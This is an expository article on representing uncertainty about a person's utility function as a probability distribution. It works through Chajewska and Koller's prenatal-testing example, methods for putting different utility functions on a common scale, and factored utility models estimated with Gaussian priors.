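# Learning a probability distribution over a person's utility function and acting on it

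## Utility functions and what it means to be uncertain about one

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the person it describes prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. A doctor, adviser or piece of software choosing on someone's behalf needs this function to work out the best option, but almost never has all of it. One response is to treat the utility function itself as unknown. The agent gives it a probability distribution, learns that distribution from other people and from the person's own answers and choices, and picks the action that does best on average. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) set out this idea in a form that a computer could fit to data, using an example from medicine.

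### Utility and gambles

The simplest utility function records only an order. If someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 express this, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Such ordinal numbers are no use for comparing gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows why with two coin flips, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

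A cardinal utility function also fixes the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, and a person's preferences over gambles reveal those gaps. Suppose the traveller would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain and with a lottery that has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then has to sit at 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. For a gamble L with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the general formula is

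EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and gives the new function u′ = 4u + 1. Every gamble keeps its rank. For example, an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff is worth 0.5 on the first scale and 3 on the second, below Bangkok on both. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant preserves the ranking, so a person's preferences determine the function only up to its zero and its unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The choice of scale does matter when averaging several utility functions, which makes sense only after they have a common scale.

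The case for ranking gambles by expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and if they rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B (continuity). If A is better than B, then a 30 per cent chance of A is better than a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same (independence). Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity matters most for measuring utility, because it guarantees that some probability of getting A rather than C makes the lottery as good as B.

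### The standard gamble

The standard gamble finds that break-even point by interview. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes its use in medicine. The interviewer assigns utility 1 to a best outcome and 0 to a worst outcome. The patient then imagines having a condition that limits her activities, and being offered an experimental pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer asks whether she would take the pill, varying p until her answer changes. That value of p is her utility for the condition. *Standard gamble* (YHEC, 2016), a health economics reference page, gives the example of a respondent who is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75 per cent. Her utility for the health state is 0.75, so ten years in it count as much as 7.5 years in full health.

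The procedure is slow, and its results are less exact than the calculation makes them look. Most interviewers lower p in small steps, while others halve the interval each time or jump between high and low values. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the final number depends on the sequence used. People also answer most reliably when p is far from their break-even point and make most of their mistakes close to it, where the measurement is made. YHEC notes that the method assumes respondents can interpret complicated probabilities and have no bias towards certain outcomes. In another common technique, the visual analogue scale, people mark each outcome on a line between best and worst. The two techniques give such different numbers for the same people that Chajewska and Koller treated the results as two separate databases.

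### A decision with 108 outcomes

Their medical case was prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman could have chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis, or no test. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. CVS raises it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier. After getting a result, the woman may choose to end the pregnancy. Either a miscarriage or a termination may lower her chances of a later pregnancy.

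Five attributes describe each outcome: the test (none, CVS or amniocentesis), the fetus's status (normal or affected), the loss of the pregnancy (none, miscarriage or termination), what the woman knows about the fetus (nothing, something accurate or something inaccurate), and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 possible outcomes. In one of them, the fetus is normal, the woman has CVS and gets an accurate result, the test causes a miscarriage, and she has no successful pregnancy afterward.

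Simplifying the list and removing the very unlikely outcomes still leaves 66. Interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so eliciting one woman's complete utility function would take more than six hours. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that people tire after the first few questions and give inconsistent answers much more often. The study that supplied their data covered only 22 outcomes per woman, and 19 of its 70 subjects still did not finish the interview.

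Laboratories can now test fetal DNA in the mother's blood, though most countries still use the invasive tests extensively, according to *20-year experience on prenatal diagnosis in a reference university medical genetics center*.

As a shortcut, clinicians used one "universal" utility function for every patient, which led to the blanket recommendation that all women over 35 have a test. A woman's age affects the decision because the probability of an abnormality rises with it, but it doesn't show how she weighs a miscarriage against the birth of an affected child. Chajewska and colleagues found that these attitudes considerably influenced which action was best. An adviser who skips the interview therefore risks recommending the wrong test, but most patients can't sit through a full one.

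### A utility as a random variable

Chajewska and Koller gave up on the exact number and treated the utility as a random variable. For example, a doctor doesn't know a patient's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a miscarriage followed by a successful pregnancy. The doctor can represent this uncertainty with probabilities, just as they would for the fetus's status before the test. The utility then has a density, a curve whose area between any two values is the probability that the true utility lies between them. The patient's own preferences may be definite, in which case the spread of the curve describes only the doctor's ignorance.

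With 66 outcomes there is one joint density over all 66 utilities, and much of its usefulness lies in the connections between them. A woman who gives a low value to one outcome that involves a miscarriage will probably give low values to others, so a single answer shifts the estimates for outcomes that nobody has asked her about. (Chajewska and Koller used a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell-shaped densities with one for each subpopulation.)

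A travel agent must book one of three flights for a customer. The agent thinks the customer's utility function is u1 with probability 0.6 or u2 with probability 0.4. Each function assigns every flight a value in dollars, which is what the flight would be worth to the customer if that function were the right one.

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (probability 0.6) | 400 | 200 | 300 |
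| u2 (probability 0.4) | 350 | 650 | 600 |
| Average | 380 | 380 | 420 |

The average for flight C is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 600 = 420, so the agent books C, even though it comes second under both functions. An agent that treated the more likely function as certain would book A, and if u2 were the true one, the customer would be 300 dollars worse off than on flight B. Booking C leaves the customer at most 100 dollars worse off than the best flight under the true function.

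Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity in the bottom row *expected* expected utility, because the agent generally averages over both what may happen and what the person may want. He warns that the agent's decisions depend on the scale chosen for each utility function. Here, every utility function is measured in dollars, so they share a scale.

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are the agent's prior, its distribution before it sees a piece of evidence. The posterior is its distribution afterwards. To compute the posterior by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each function by the probability that someone with that function would give the observed answer, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent asks the customer to choose between A and C, and that people with u1 pick A nine times in ten and people with u2 once in ten. If the customer picks A,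 the products are 0.54 and 0.04, which gives posterior probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.07. The averages for A, B and C become roughly 397, 231 and 321 dollars, so the agent should now book A. Weaker evidence might not have changed the agent's choice, because C remains the best option as long as the probability of u1 is between 1/3 and 5/7.

### One person's preferences and many people's

The 0.6 in the table can mean that the agent is 60% confident this particular customer has u1, or that 60% of all customers have u1 and 40% have u2. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same.

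Enough questions will bring the agent's uncertainty about one customer's tastes close to zero, but the differences among a hundred customers remain however well the agent knows each of them. The sensible action can differ too. Flight C is a reasonable hedge for a single customer whose tastes are unknown. If the agent knows the tastes of a hundred customers, booking C for everyone gives each of them a second-best flight, worth 420 dollars on average, when separate bookings would have averaged 500.

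Chajewska and Koller's method uses the way utility functions vary across a group to represent uncertainty about one person's utility function. Medical centres already collected utility functions from groups of patients, mostly for cost-benefit studies of new treatments. An analyst can fit a density to such a database and use it as the prior for a new patient, then narrow it down using her answers to questions about her preferences. Analysts can consult experts about the probabilities in a decision problem, but there is no expert on a stranger's preferences, and the nearest substitute is a record of what similar people wanted.

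Data from the population can also help catch errors in noisy answers. If a patient's stated utilities would be very rare in the group, either she is unusual or she has made a mistake, and Chajewska and Koller suggest asking her further questions to find out which. They also propose smoothing, which moves the estimate of her utilities partway towards the pattern in the group. This removes error for most people but can introduce it for someone whose tastes really are rare, so the further questions matter most for her.

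All this assumes that the new person resembles a random draw from the people in the database, and small differences in circumstances can break that assumption. Chajewska and Koller mention that people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A Canadian survey, *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025), found a similar gap between pregnant and non-pregnant women. Both groups wanted the same things from a screening programme, such as a higher detection rate and a lower risk of miscarriage, but the pregnant women were willing to pay more for them and cared less about the cost. A prior based on the non-pregnant women would correctly predict what pregnant women prefer but misjudge how strongly they prefer it. Chajewska and Koller's data came from women at a single centre in San Francisco,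 recruited from a counselling session for those still undecided about prenatal testing, so it may not apply to women who had already made up their minds.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Game theorists had put probabilities on other people's utilities long before. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs, and therefore each other's payoff functions. The first firm needs a belief about the second firm's payoffs, then a belief about the second firm's belief about the first firm's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by treating each player as a random draw from a hypothetical population of "types", each with its own payoff function and information. Every player knows their own type and the probabilities that govern the draw.

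This already uses a population as a prior, though an imaginary one. Harsanyi remarks that it is often convenient to regard a player's subjective probabilities as estimates of unknown frequencies, which connects the two readings of the distribution. He also observes that one may be sure a rival prefers more money to less and still have no idea how much risk the rival would take to get it. In such cases, which arise well beyond games, the order of the outcomes is common knowledge but the cardinal utility function is not.

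In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that people can be uncertain about their own utility functions. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that standard theory lets people revise their probabilities when they learn something, but not their utilities. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, explains their theory with a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana, and so does not yet know her true preference between the two. If she buys fruit only once, she should choose by her average utility for each, as in ordinary theory. If she will buy fruit again tomorrow, trying a banana also helps her learn her preferences, so it can be worth buying one even when she expects to enjoy an apple more today.

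Houlding accepts the theory but rejects some of Cyert and DeGroot's arguments for it. They thought it could explain why fashions come and go, and also the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles that fits no fixed utility function. Houlding thinks the paradox has more to do with people misunderstanding what their choices imply, and that fashions more probably reflect real changes in taste than people discovering what they like. He does report some evidence that shoppers experiment. Erdem and Keane studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which people try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one in which they always buy what looks best at the moment, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

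A third line of work did not use probabilities. Martin Weber's *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985) uses a person's ratings of a few hypothetical alternatives, along with extra information such as pairwise comparisons, to determine the whole set of utility functions consistent with them. His *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987) covers the wider subject. A set of utility functions shows which ones are still possible but not how probable each one is, so it is not enough to calculate the bottom row of the flight table, which depends on the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Chajewska and Koller obtained their weights from the 51 women in San Francisco who had completed the interview.

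## Putting different utility functions on one scale

The averages in the flight table depend on the agent's probabilities and on the size of one unit of u1 relative to one unit of u2. The customer's choices cannot reveal this relative size. Suppose the agent now gives u1 a probability of 0.7 and u2 a probability of 0.3. In dollars, flight A averages 385, B 335 and C 390, so the agent books C. Tripling every value of u1 changes none of the preferences it describes, but the averages become 945, 615 and 810, and the agent books A.

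Adding a constant to a utility function, by contrast, does not change the ranking. If u2 goes up by 100 for every flight, each average rises by 30, so only the relative size of the units matters. Suppose the agent multiplies u2 by k and leaves u1 alone. The averages are then 280 + 105k for A, 140 + 195k for B and 210 + 180k for C. Flight A has the highest average when k is below about 0.93, C when k is between 0.93 and 4.67, and B when k is above that, so each flight is the best choice on some scale.

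Changing the scale has the same effect on the decision as changing the probabilities. Setting k to 2/3 turns odds of 7 to 3 in favour of u1 into 7 to 2, as if the agent had raised the probability of u1 from 0.70 to 0.78. An agent can therefore estimate the probabilities perfectly and still book the wrong flight because of a careless choice of scale.

### The same flights on three scales

Two common ways to remove arbitrary units use only the values in each function. Range scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. This gives flights A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 0.5 under u1, and 0, 1 and 0.83 under u2. Variance scaling subtracts each function's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. For u1, the mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 82, so the rescaled values are 1.22, −1.22 and 0. For u2, the mean is 533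 and the standard deviation is 131, so the rescaled values are −1.40, 0.89 and 0.51.

| Average with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 385 | 335 | 390 | C |
| Range scaling | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | A |
| Variance scaling | 0.44 | −0.59 | 0.15 | A |

The values of u2 are more spread out in dollars than those of u1, so range scaling and variance scaling both shrink u2 relative to u1. Range scaling gives k = 0.67 and variance scaling gives k = 0.62. Both are below 0.93, the value of k at which the booking changes.

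Sometimes a routine step sets the scale implicitly. Many models score an option by multiplying each of its attributes by a weight and adding up the results. Since doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking, analysts normalise them so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses both conventions and converts between them, which is harmless for describing one person's ranking.

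The way we scale the weights can change which option has the higher average utility. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a traveller cares only about speed, with weights 1 and 0, and a 50% chance that they care equally about speed and comfort, with weights 0.5 and 0.5. Train X scores 5 for speed and 1 for comfort, and train Y scores 2 and 9. With weights that add up to 1, X averages 4.0 and Y 3.75. If we instead scale each pair of weights to be a vector of length 1, the second pair becomes 0.71 and 0.71, and Y has the higher average, 4.89 to 4.62.

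### Boutilier's condition

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studies averages like those in the flight table. For a decision d that leads to outcome s with probability P(s | d), the expected expected utility is

EEU(d) = Σ P(u) × [Σ P(s | d) × u(s)]

The inner sum is ordinary expected utility, and all its values come from one candidate function. The outer sum adds values from different functions, so it depends on each function's units. In an earlier paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier addressed this only in a footnote, where he said that the average needs certain "calibration assumptions" and invited worried readers to think of the utilities as amounts of money.

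In 2003 Boutilier used the axioms of decision theory to work out when averaging over the candidate utility functions makes sense. He requires all the candidates to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, which the agent sets to 1 and 0 in every function.

The standard gamble shows why the agent can average utilities across the candidate functions. Suppose an option has utility 0.4 under the first function and 0.35 under the second. If the first function is right, the person finds the option exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. If the second is right, the chance of the best outcome is 35 per cent. Because both gambles have the same best and worst outcomes, the agent can combine them into one. If the functions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the option is equivalent to a gamble with a 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3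 × 0.35 = 38.5 per cent chance of the best outcome. Under every candidate function, a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent can rank options by that chance.

The flight table violates the condition as badly as possible, because flight A is the best outcome under u1 and the worst under u2, and flight B is the reverse. After range scaling, a value of 1 represents flight A in u1 and flight B in u2. A's average of 0.70 is just the probability that A is the customer's favourite, while C's average of 0.60 does not correspond to the probability of any event.

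Adding outcomes to the list can fix this. Suppose it also includes getting nothing, which has the lowest utility under both functions, and getting 1,000 dollars in cash, which has the highest. If the customer is risk-neutral over such sums, a flight worth 400 dollars to her is as good as a 40 per cent chance of the 1,000. The three averages are then 0.385, 0.335 and 0.390, and the agent books C, as it did when utility was measured in dollars.

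### Shared anchor outcomes

Outcomes that fix the scale in this way are called anchors. They are easy to find when the outcomes are sums of money and nobody prefers less to more. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), for instance, every candidate function equals 0 at the smallest amount and 1 at the largest.

Medicine has no such natural endpoints. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues point out in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998) that the worst outcome on a list is not equally bad for everyone. They describe a common practice of adding the decision maker's own death to the list, presuming that its value is "equally abysmal for everyone". In their prenatal database, the bottom anchor was the pregnant woman's death, and the top anchor was a healthy pregnancy and baby, with the mother knowing throughout that the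 baby had no disease.

That presumption is the method's weak point. Boutilier's condition ensures that everyone agrees which outcome is best and which is worst, but people can still differ in how much the gap between the two matters to them. For the same reason, two pairs of anchors that both meet the condition can lead to different decisions.

Suppose an agent must choose for someone between 36 dollars for certain and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. The person's utility is equally likely to be proportional to money or to its square root. If both functions are scaled to equal 0 at 0 dollars and 1 at 100 dollars, the certain sum has a utility of 0.36 under the first and 0.60 under the second, an average of 0.48. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.50 under both, so the agent takes the flip. If both functions are instead scaled to equal 1 at 400 dollars, an amount neither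 option can pay, the certain sum averages 0.195 and the flip 0.1875, so the agent takes the 36 dollars.

Defenders of anchors can reply that each of these averages still has a definite meaning, as a chance of winning 100 dollars or a chance of winning 400. The analyst can then look for the pair of anchors whose difference in utility is most plausibly the same for everyone, and life and death are a better candidate than most. A person who is unsure of her own tastes may be able to supply the missing comparison herself. For example, she could rank eating a banana and finding that she loves it against eating an apple and finding that she is tired of apples.

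The anchors do not have to be the best and worst outcomes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, note that their method for measuring one person's utilities works with any two anchors that differ in utility. Two anchors also work for several candidate functions if all the functions rank them in the same order, though some utilities will then fall below 0 or rise above 1. If a candidate function gives the anchors nearly equal utilities, rescaling greatly magnifies its other utility differences. No two flights in the flight table can serve as anchors, because u1 and u2 rank all three in opposite orders.

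### Money

Pricing every outcome in dollars fixes the unit without having to find a best and a worst outcome. It assumes that a dollar means the same under every candidate function. If the customers with u2 are richer, they may offer 650 dollars for flight B without wanting it more than a poorer customer wants a flight they would offer 400 dollars for. Even a small error in this assumption can change the booking. If a dollar matters only 90 per cent as much to a customer with u2, A averages 374.5 and C 372, so the agent should book A.

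The value of an extra dollar can also change with the amount. If the customer's utility rises with the square root of money, and the anchors are again 0 and 1,000 dollars, A scores 0.620 and C scores 0.616. Prices can be used as utilities only if the customer is risk-neutral over the sums involved.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares several ways of combining utility functions. In the comments, one reader suggested giving a dollar the same value in every function, but objected that a function that hardly depends on money would then get a huge weight, because under that function everything else is worth a great many dollars. The proposed remedy was to replace the dollar with a small fraction of everything a person owns.

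Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar reflects only a function's local behaviour, so two nearly identical functions can get very different weights. The reader replied that most real decisions concern small changes, and that diminishing returns link the value of one dollar to the value of many. The reader later found a fault in using the method to divide resources between moral theories. When a theory receives less money, each further dollar is worth more under that theory, which lowers its weight and reduces its share again. The reader still thought the method sensible for learning what a person wants.

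### Range and variance scaling

Range and variance scaling need no anchors or prices, so an analyst can apply them to data others have already collected. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend variance scaling. They mainly discuss a person unsure which moral theory is right, but they note that comparing utilities between people is formally the same problem. Their guiding principle, "equal say", is that two theories the person finds equally probable should have equal influence on what she does.

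They argue that range scaling fails this test because it depends only on the two extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. Range scaling makes a single lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family.

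Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for variance scaling, one of which is geometric. A utility function over three flights is a point in three-dimensional space, and the functions that assign all three flights the same utility form a straight line. A function on that line has no influence on the decision, so distance from the line is a natural measure of a function's influence. In dollars, u1 lies about 141 from the line and u2 about 227. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving every function the same distance gives them all the same variance. The argument depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports range scaling.

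The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If the person becomes slightly more confident in a theory, her decisions should improve by that theory's standards, and the expected improvement should be the same whichever theory it is. Only variance scaling achieves this. The argument leads to a different method if one counts only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, not how much the change is worth. That method equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

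Giving each utility function equal influence is open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that more is at stake under some theories than others, and that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They disagree with one another about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare. The objection also applies to a customer's tastes. One candidate function might value the flights at 300, 301 and 302 dollars. If that function is right, the customer hardly minds which flight the agent books, yet both kinds of scaling give it as much influence as a function with gaps of hundreds of dollars.

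Their answer is to scale each function over all the decisions a person might face. A function's values can then differ only slightly between the options in one decision and greatly in another. Scaling within a single decision also makes the agent inconsistent. In the flight table with the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, range scaling ranks C above A, 0.63 to 0.60. If flight B sells out, the agent has to rescale, and A then beats C by 0.60 to 0.40, although nothing about A or C has changed.

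Scaling within the decision can make the agent's preferences cyclic. When there are only two options, it gives every function the same gap between them, so the agent chooses the option that the person more probably prefers. Suppose three equally probable functions rank the flights A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each preference has a two-thirds probability of matching the person's.

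Scaling over all decisions avoids this but is much harder, since the analyst has to know roughly where each option stands among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want to say which decision is right, whether or not anyone can compute it. Someone building an adviser can't ignore the difficulty so easily.

Armstrong shows that variance scaling, unlike range scaling, also depends on how the analyst counts the options. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and three flights, variance scaling favours C over A by 0.20 to 0.18. If the website lists C three times under different fare codes, it favours A by 0.16 to 0.15. Armstrong worries that distinctions nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can affect the result in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by how probable they seemed before any evidence,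 which could let the three listings share the weight of one flight, but somebody still has to decide which options count as the same.

Range scaling can be impractical because finding the extremes can mean searching through every possible policy. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that this is often impossible, whereas a random sample is enough to estimate a variance.

Shared anchors are the safest of these methods for an agent that is learning about one person and can still choose its questions. Their main assumption is explicit, and the analyst can at least ask people whether they agree on which anchor is better. Range and variance scaling are more useful as a fallback when the data include no anchors or prices.

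### What to fix before collecting data

The anchors must be on the list of outcomes before the first interview and be described to everyone in the same words. Interviewers should ask each person early on whether these are the best and worst outcomes on the list, and record any exceptions. For example, a woman who thinks some outcome is worse than her own death doesn't fit a scale that puts death at 0, and raising her answer to 0 would hide that preference.

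Questions about one attribute at a time can establish that a noon departure lies 80 per cent of the way from the worst departure time to the best, but not how much departure time matters compared with legroom. Braziunas and Boutilier show that putting these separate scales on a common one requires at least some questions about complete outcomes.

If money is the unit, the record needs the currency, the date, the range of amounts and something about each person's income. For range or variance scaling, it needs the set of options and their weights, chosen before anyone sees which action that choice favours. Observed choices need extra care because, in many models, larger differences in utility predict the same choices as a lower rate of mistakes. Adding up utilities across people also requires a common scale, and it raises questions of fairness that don't arise with one person.

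The analyst should keep the original answers as well as the rescaled ones, so that others can try a different scale. It also helps to report how much the units can change before the recommendation does. In the flight example, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, shrinking u2 by 7 per cent is enough to change the recommendation from C to A, but u2 would have to grow more than fourfold before B became the best choice.

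## Describing the uncertainty: utility parameters and mixtures of Gaussians

With the scale fixed, the analyst can put a probability density over utility functions. The most direct choice, a joint density over the utilities of all the outcomes, needs too many numbers. For the 108 prenatal outcomes, a single Gaussian has 108 means and 5,886 variances and covariances, and Chajewska and Koller had only 51 complete interviews to estimate them from. So they described each utility function with a shorter list of numbers, its utility parameters, and put the density over those.

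### Factored utility functions

An additive utility function has a separate subutility for each attribute and adds them up:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An additive utility function works only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute the same probabilities. Suppose holidays differ in activity and weather. One gamble offers an even chance of skiing in the cold or swimming in the warm, and another offers an even chance of skiing in the warm or swimming in the cold. Both give a 50 per cent chance of skiing and a 50 per cent chance of cold weather, so an additive function assigns them the same expected utility, although almost everyone would prefer the first.

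In a generalized additive function, each subutility can depend on a group of attributes, and the groups can overlap. If hotels also differ in whether they have a sauna or a pool, the function might be

u(activity, weather, hotel) = u₁(activity, weather) + u₂(weather, hotel)

The weather affects the value of both the activity and the hotel, but the activity doesn't affect how much better a pool is than a sauna. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced this model in the 1960s and proved that it applies exactly when the person is indifferent between two gambles whenever each combination within each group has the same probability in both. A utility function that splits into smaller functions like this is called a factored utility.

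Grouping attributes can greatly reduce the number of parameters in a utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier modelled a car rental with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. They used thirteen groups of at most five attributes, which reduced the utility function to 378 parameters.

However, overlapping groups make the subutilities ambiguous. Suppose u₁ is 10 for skiing in the cold and 5 for skiing in the warm. If we subtract 5 from u₁ and add 5 to u₂ whenever it is cold, and do the reverse whenever it is warm, every holiday keeps its total utility, but u₁ is now 5 for skiing in the cold and 10 for skiing in the warm. The values of u₁ alone therefore don't show which weather a skier prefers, so there is no point in asking anyone to state them.

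One remedy is to write everything in terms of complete holidays. With a default activity a₀ and a default hotel h₀,

u(a, w, h) = u(a, w, h₀) + u(a₀, w, h) − u(a₀, w, h₀)

Each term on the right is the utility of a holiday that a person could imagine and value. The analyst can also test the equation by asking about the holiday on the left and checking whether the answer matches.

### An orthogonal basis

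Chajewska and Koller remove the ambiguity by building every utility function from a fixed set of basis functions. The utility parameters are the coefficients of these basis functions. The basis functions are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying the values of any two of them at each outcome and adding up the products gives zero. As a result, each factored utility function has exactly one set of coefficients.

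An attribute with two values has two basis functions. One equals 1 for both values, and the other equals 1 for the first value and −1 for the second. The basis for a group of attributes consists of every product of one basis function from each attribute. The table shows this basis for activity and weather, with one traveller's utilities in the last column.

| | Constant | Activity | Weather | Activity × weather | Utility |
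|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing, cold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Skiing, warm | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Swimming, cold | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Swimming, warm | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Coefficient | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | |

We find each coefficient by multiplying its column by the utilities, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the column's squares, which is 4 here. For the product column this gives (0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.3. The traveller slightly prefers skiing, has no general preference about the weather, and cares most about having the right weather for the activity. An additive function has no product column, so it can't represent this last preference. Chajewska and Koller report that earlier researchers used linear regression to look for additive structure in databases of utilities and rarely found it.

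For an attribute with three values, the basis functions are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The second compares the first value with the last, and the third compares the middle value with the other two. If the three values have utilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the coefficients are 0.5, 0.45 and −0.05. The middle utility, for example, is 0.5 + 0 × 0.45 + (−2) × (−0.05) = 0.6.

Now take four attributes A, B, C and D, each with three values, which makes 81 outcomes. Suppose the utility function splits into the groups {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}. Their bases have 3, 9 and 9 functions, but some functions appear more than once. The groups {B, C} and {C, D} share the three functions that depend only on C, and {A} shares the constant function with each of the others. Subtracting these overlaps removes the constant once too often, so we add it back:

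3 + 9 + 9 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 17

We can check this by counting the functions directly: there is one constant, two functions for each of the four attributes, four products for B with C and four for C with D. The function therefore has 17 parameters instead of 81, and the covariance matrix of a Gaussian over them has 153 distinct entries instead of 3,321. The number of parameters grows at most in proportion to the number of groups, but exponentially with the size of each group. (Chajewska and Koller's printed formula for the general case has union signs where their argument needs intersections.)

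### From types to stated utilities

Chajewska and Koller assume that the population consists of several types, and that people of the same type have statistically similar utility functions. Their model describes how one person's stated utilities arise:

1. The person has type t with probability P(t).
2. Given the type, a Gaussian with mean μₜ and covariance matrix Σₜ generates the person's parameters w.
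3. The matrix Aₜ converts the parameters into true utilities, u* = Aₜw.
4. The person states u = u* + ε, where ε is white noise: an independent Gaussian error for each outcome, with mean 0 and variance σₜ².

Each row of Aₜ lists the values of the basis functions for one outcome. In the holiday table, the row for skiing in warm weather is 1, 1, −1, −1. Multiplying this row by the coefficient vector (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.3) gives the outcome's utility, 0.3.

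The matrix depends on t because different types can have different factorisations. For example, some people might value a hotel the same whatever the weather, while for others its value might depend on the weather. The second type has more parameters.

The assumption of white noise is the most doubtful part of the model. If someone misunderstands probabilities and understates every utility, her errors all go in the same direction, and the model will treat part of them as her tastes. The noise term also includes any real preference that the chosen factorisation can't express.

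### Estimating one person's parameters

Suppose for now that the agent knows the person's type, so that we can leave out the subscript t. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to the density of the stated utilities given w, multiplied by the prior density of w. Both are Gaussian, so taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constants leaves two squared terms:

E(w) = ‖Aw − u‖² / 2σ² + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

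The first term is ordinary least squares: it is small when the parameters reproduce the stated utilities. The second is small when the parameters are typical of the person's type. Minimising the sum is therefore a regularised least-squares problem, in which the prior supplies the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

ŵ = (AᵀA/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Aᵀu/σ² + Σ⁻¹μ)

Because the posterior is Gaussian, ŵ is both its peak and its mean. Its covariance matrix is the first factor, (AᵀA/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹. If the person has valued only some of the outcomes, A and u contain only the rows for those outcomes, and the prior still makes the solution unique.

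With a single parameter, the formula is a weighted average of the stated value and the prior mean, with weights 1/σ² and 1/Σ. The noisier the answer, the closer the estimate stays to the prior mean.

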